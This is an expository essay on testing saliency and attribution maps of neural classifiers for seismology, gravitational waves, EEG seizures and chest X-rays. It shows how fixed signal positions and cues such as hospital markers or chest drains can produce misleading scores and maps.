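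The NEIC score supports neither the response claim nor the recovery claim. Scoring a fixed guess would have revealed the problem before use, because its error would have been about zero. A fixed position can also inflate detection scores. In another dataset, LenDB, the first arrival is always at a similar place in the window. The two models with a view of the whole window had AUCs of 0.98 on it, compared with 0.94 or 0.95 for the next three.

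Cutting windows at random from longer recordings avoids the join. *PickBlue* (2023), which adapts these models to seismometers on the ocean floor, selected its data so that arrivals were spread evenly over the windows.

### Gravitational waves

When two black holes spiral into each other, they emit a gravitational wave that rises in pitch and strength until they merge. Early neural-network detectors classified one-second windows as containing such a signal or not, and the training windows usually had the merger near the end. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, argued that this was the wrong task, for several reasons:

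- A search has to find times in a continuous recording. A sliding window will often contain only part of a signal, and there is no principled way to label it.
- If successive windows give the answers yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes around one merger, it is unclear how many detections and false alarms to count.
- The network's output depends partly on how common signals are in its training windows, and they are far more common there than in real recordings. A false-alarm rate measured on similar windows therefore doesn't carry over to a real search. That rate also gives every detection the same confidence, whether the signal is strong or faint.
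- Fully connected layers can learn to use only the region where the merger always occurs. They raised this as a risk and did not test for it.

Their replacement had no fully connected layers. It stacked 12 convolutional layers, each combining two values, and the gap between those values doubled with each layer, from 1 to 2,048 samples. Each output therefore depended on 4,096 samples, or two seconds of data. Such a network can't encode where in the window a stretch of data lies if it uses no padding, so they could safely leave the merger at the same place in every training example.

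The network learned from position labels, which were 1 for the 0.2 seconds around each merger and 0 elsewhere. On simulated signals added to real detector noise, it found 89% of mergers to within 0.05 seconds, with one false alarm every 19.5 minutes on average. It also found all ten catalogued black-hole mergers but missed a neutron-star merger, a type it had not trained on. The network therefore located mergers well, but the experiment did not separate the effect of its architecture from that of the position labels.

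The response claim is less secure. Gebhard and colleagues altered pure noise until the network reported a merger at a chosen moment. Some of the alterations looked like a merger's rising signal, but others did not. They succeeded even when they set the input to zero for a quarter of a second around the reported time. So the output at time t can depend entirely on the input before and after t. These inputs were artificial, and nobody knows how often real noise resembles them.

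Sasaoka, Koyama and colleagues (2024) returned to fixed positions in *Comparative study of 1D and 2D convolutional neural network models*, training networks on four-second windows with the merger always between 3.8 and 3.9 seconds. They used integrated gradients to map which parts of the signal mattered. For black holes, the map peaked at the merger for a network that reads the raw signal, but covered the black holes' whole approach to each other for one that reads spectrograms.

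We'd expect this peak from a network that recognises mergers, but also from one that has learned to check for anything strong at 3.85 seconds. A readout that always marked 3.85 seconds would fall within Gebhard and colleagues' 0.05-second tolerance every time. The maps are also averages over ten noise samples added to a single signal of each type. Averaging makes the maps steadier, but doesn't test whether the peak would move if the merger were elsewhere in the window.

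Cutting the same signals so that the merger falls at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, as in the earlier shift tests, would show whether the score or the map depends on the merger's position in the window. Sasaoka and colleagues suggest sliding the window in steps of 0.1 seconds, which would work even if the network responds only to mergers near 3.85 seconds. But this would produce many more false alarms. With a false-alarm probability of 0.001 per window, separate four-second windows give about one false alarm an hour. Steps of 0.1 seconds give 36,000 windows an hour and about 36 false alarms, although neighbouring windows would often produce them together.

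### Seizures in brain recordings

Neurologists diagnose epilepsy partly from EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity made with scalp electrodes. Covert, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Automatic Seizure Detection*, cut EEGs into 96-second windows and labelled a window positive if a seizure *began* in it.

This label differs from "contains seizure activity". If the cuts fall at random, a 50-second seizure, which is about average, runs past the end of its window about half the time. The next window then contains seizure activity but has a negative label, unless another seizure begins there. A classifier that learned this label perfectly would respond to the start of a seizure, and a faithful readout would mark the start rather than the whole seizure. Covert and colleagues discarded 90% of the negative training examples, so few negative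 windows with seizure activity may have remained.

The network could preserve timing to some extent. Its last convolutional block still had 38 time steps, or one every 2.5 seconds, and the layers after it gave each step separate weights. The readout averaged the gradients of five trained networks and then took the absolute value. A single network tended to highlight only some of the relevant parts, so the averaged map doesn't describe how any one classifier works.

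They showed the map for one window and asked a clinician to describe the same recording. The clinician said the patient was asleep until 40 to 45 seconds in, when faster brain activity and muscle signals appeared as the patient woke. The fast activity was strongest on the left and continued to the end. The map also emphasised activity from 40 seconds onwards, especially on the left.

This shows that the map matched the clinician's judgment for one window. It is weak evidence about recovery in general, because the activity filled more than half of the window, so a random point would fall inside it more often than not. It doesn't establish the response claim either, because the seizure coincided with waking up and muscle activity. A classifier that detected only the muscle signals could have produced a similar map. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that muscle activity can be a strong sign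 of a seizure even when they leave out the electrodes most involved.

Better tests were possible. The window labels came from seizure times that an epileptologist had already marked. Comparing both the map's peaks and a fixed guess with those times across the 171 test seizures would have measured how well the map located the seizures. Scoring windows in which patients woke without a seizure would have shown how much the classifier relied on waking.

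Recent work uses much shorter windows. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, trained five networks to classify two-second windows as seizure or non-seizure, with about 88% accuracy. The labels came from marked seizure intervals, so at this length they are close to position labels, and timing within a window matters little. The question was instead *where in the brain* a seizure starts, which no label included. To answer it, they converted integrated gradients for the electrodes into attributions for places in the brain:

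Bᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Aⱼ / xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the voltage at electrode j, Aⱼ is its attribution, zᵢ is the estimated activity at place i, and Wⱼᵢ is how strongly that activity reaches electrode j.

They divided the brain into five regions and selected the region with the highest attribution in the first 30 seconds of a seizure. This matched the seizure origin in the clinical notes about 50% of the time. Choosing a region at random would be right 20% of the time, but 45 of the 124 patients had seizures that began in the right rear region, so always guessing that region would be right for 36% of patients. The attribution maps therefore seem to contain some information about the origin, though less than the comparison with 20% suggests.

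That information may come from the estimated activity of each region, zᵢ, rather than from the classifier. The formula multiplies by zᵢ, so a very active region can get a high attribution even if the network treats it no differently from the others. The simulated recordings in Shama and colleagues' check can't rule this out, because each had only one active source. Ranking regions by estimated activity alone, and repeating the analysis with untrained networks, would show what the trained networks add.

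### Hospital markers and chest drains

Cutting windows at random doesn't help when the misleading cue is part of the scene. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. The pneumonia label was on 34% of the images from one system and about 1% from the other. The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking images from the first two systems only by which system they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

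Another network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly. Its maps highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal marker that technicians place there. This shows that the marker reveals the hospital, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia network used the marker. Zech and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the training data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network scored higher on data from those two systems than it did with equal rates, but the gain didn't carry over to the third system.

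DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The maps often highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs. Editing the images, for instance by swapping markers between X-rays, changed the networks' output. The response claim therefore failed at least in part, and the maps were useful because they helped identify the cue.

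Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, where the patients are untreated and most need a diagnosis.

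An attribution map of a classifier that relies on a drain can be sharp and stable, because a drain is narrow, has high contrast and looks much the same in every patient. Retraining will probably produce the same map, because the drain remains the easiest cue to learn. Randomising the weights will change the map, and covering the marked area will lower the score. We'd want these results from a faithful map, and this map is faithful, because it shows the cue the classifier uses.

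Comparisons with a fixed position would expose a marker that is always in the same corner, but not a drain, whose position varies between patients. Even scoring against position labels can miss the problem, because the drain often lies next to the collapsed lung and may fall inside the region a radiologist marks. A map that highlights the drain may also look medically reasonable, so a doctor has less reason to be suspicious of it than of a map that highlights a corner marker. The most direct checks are to report scores separately for patients with and without a drain, and to erase the drain from positive X-rays or add one to negative X-rays.
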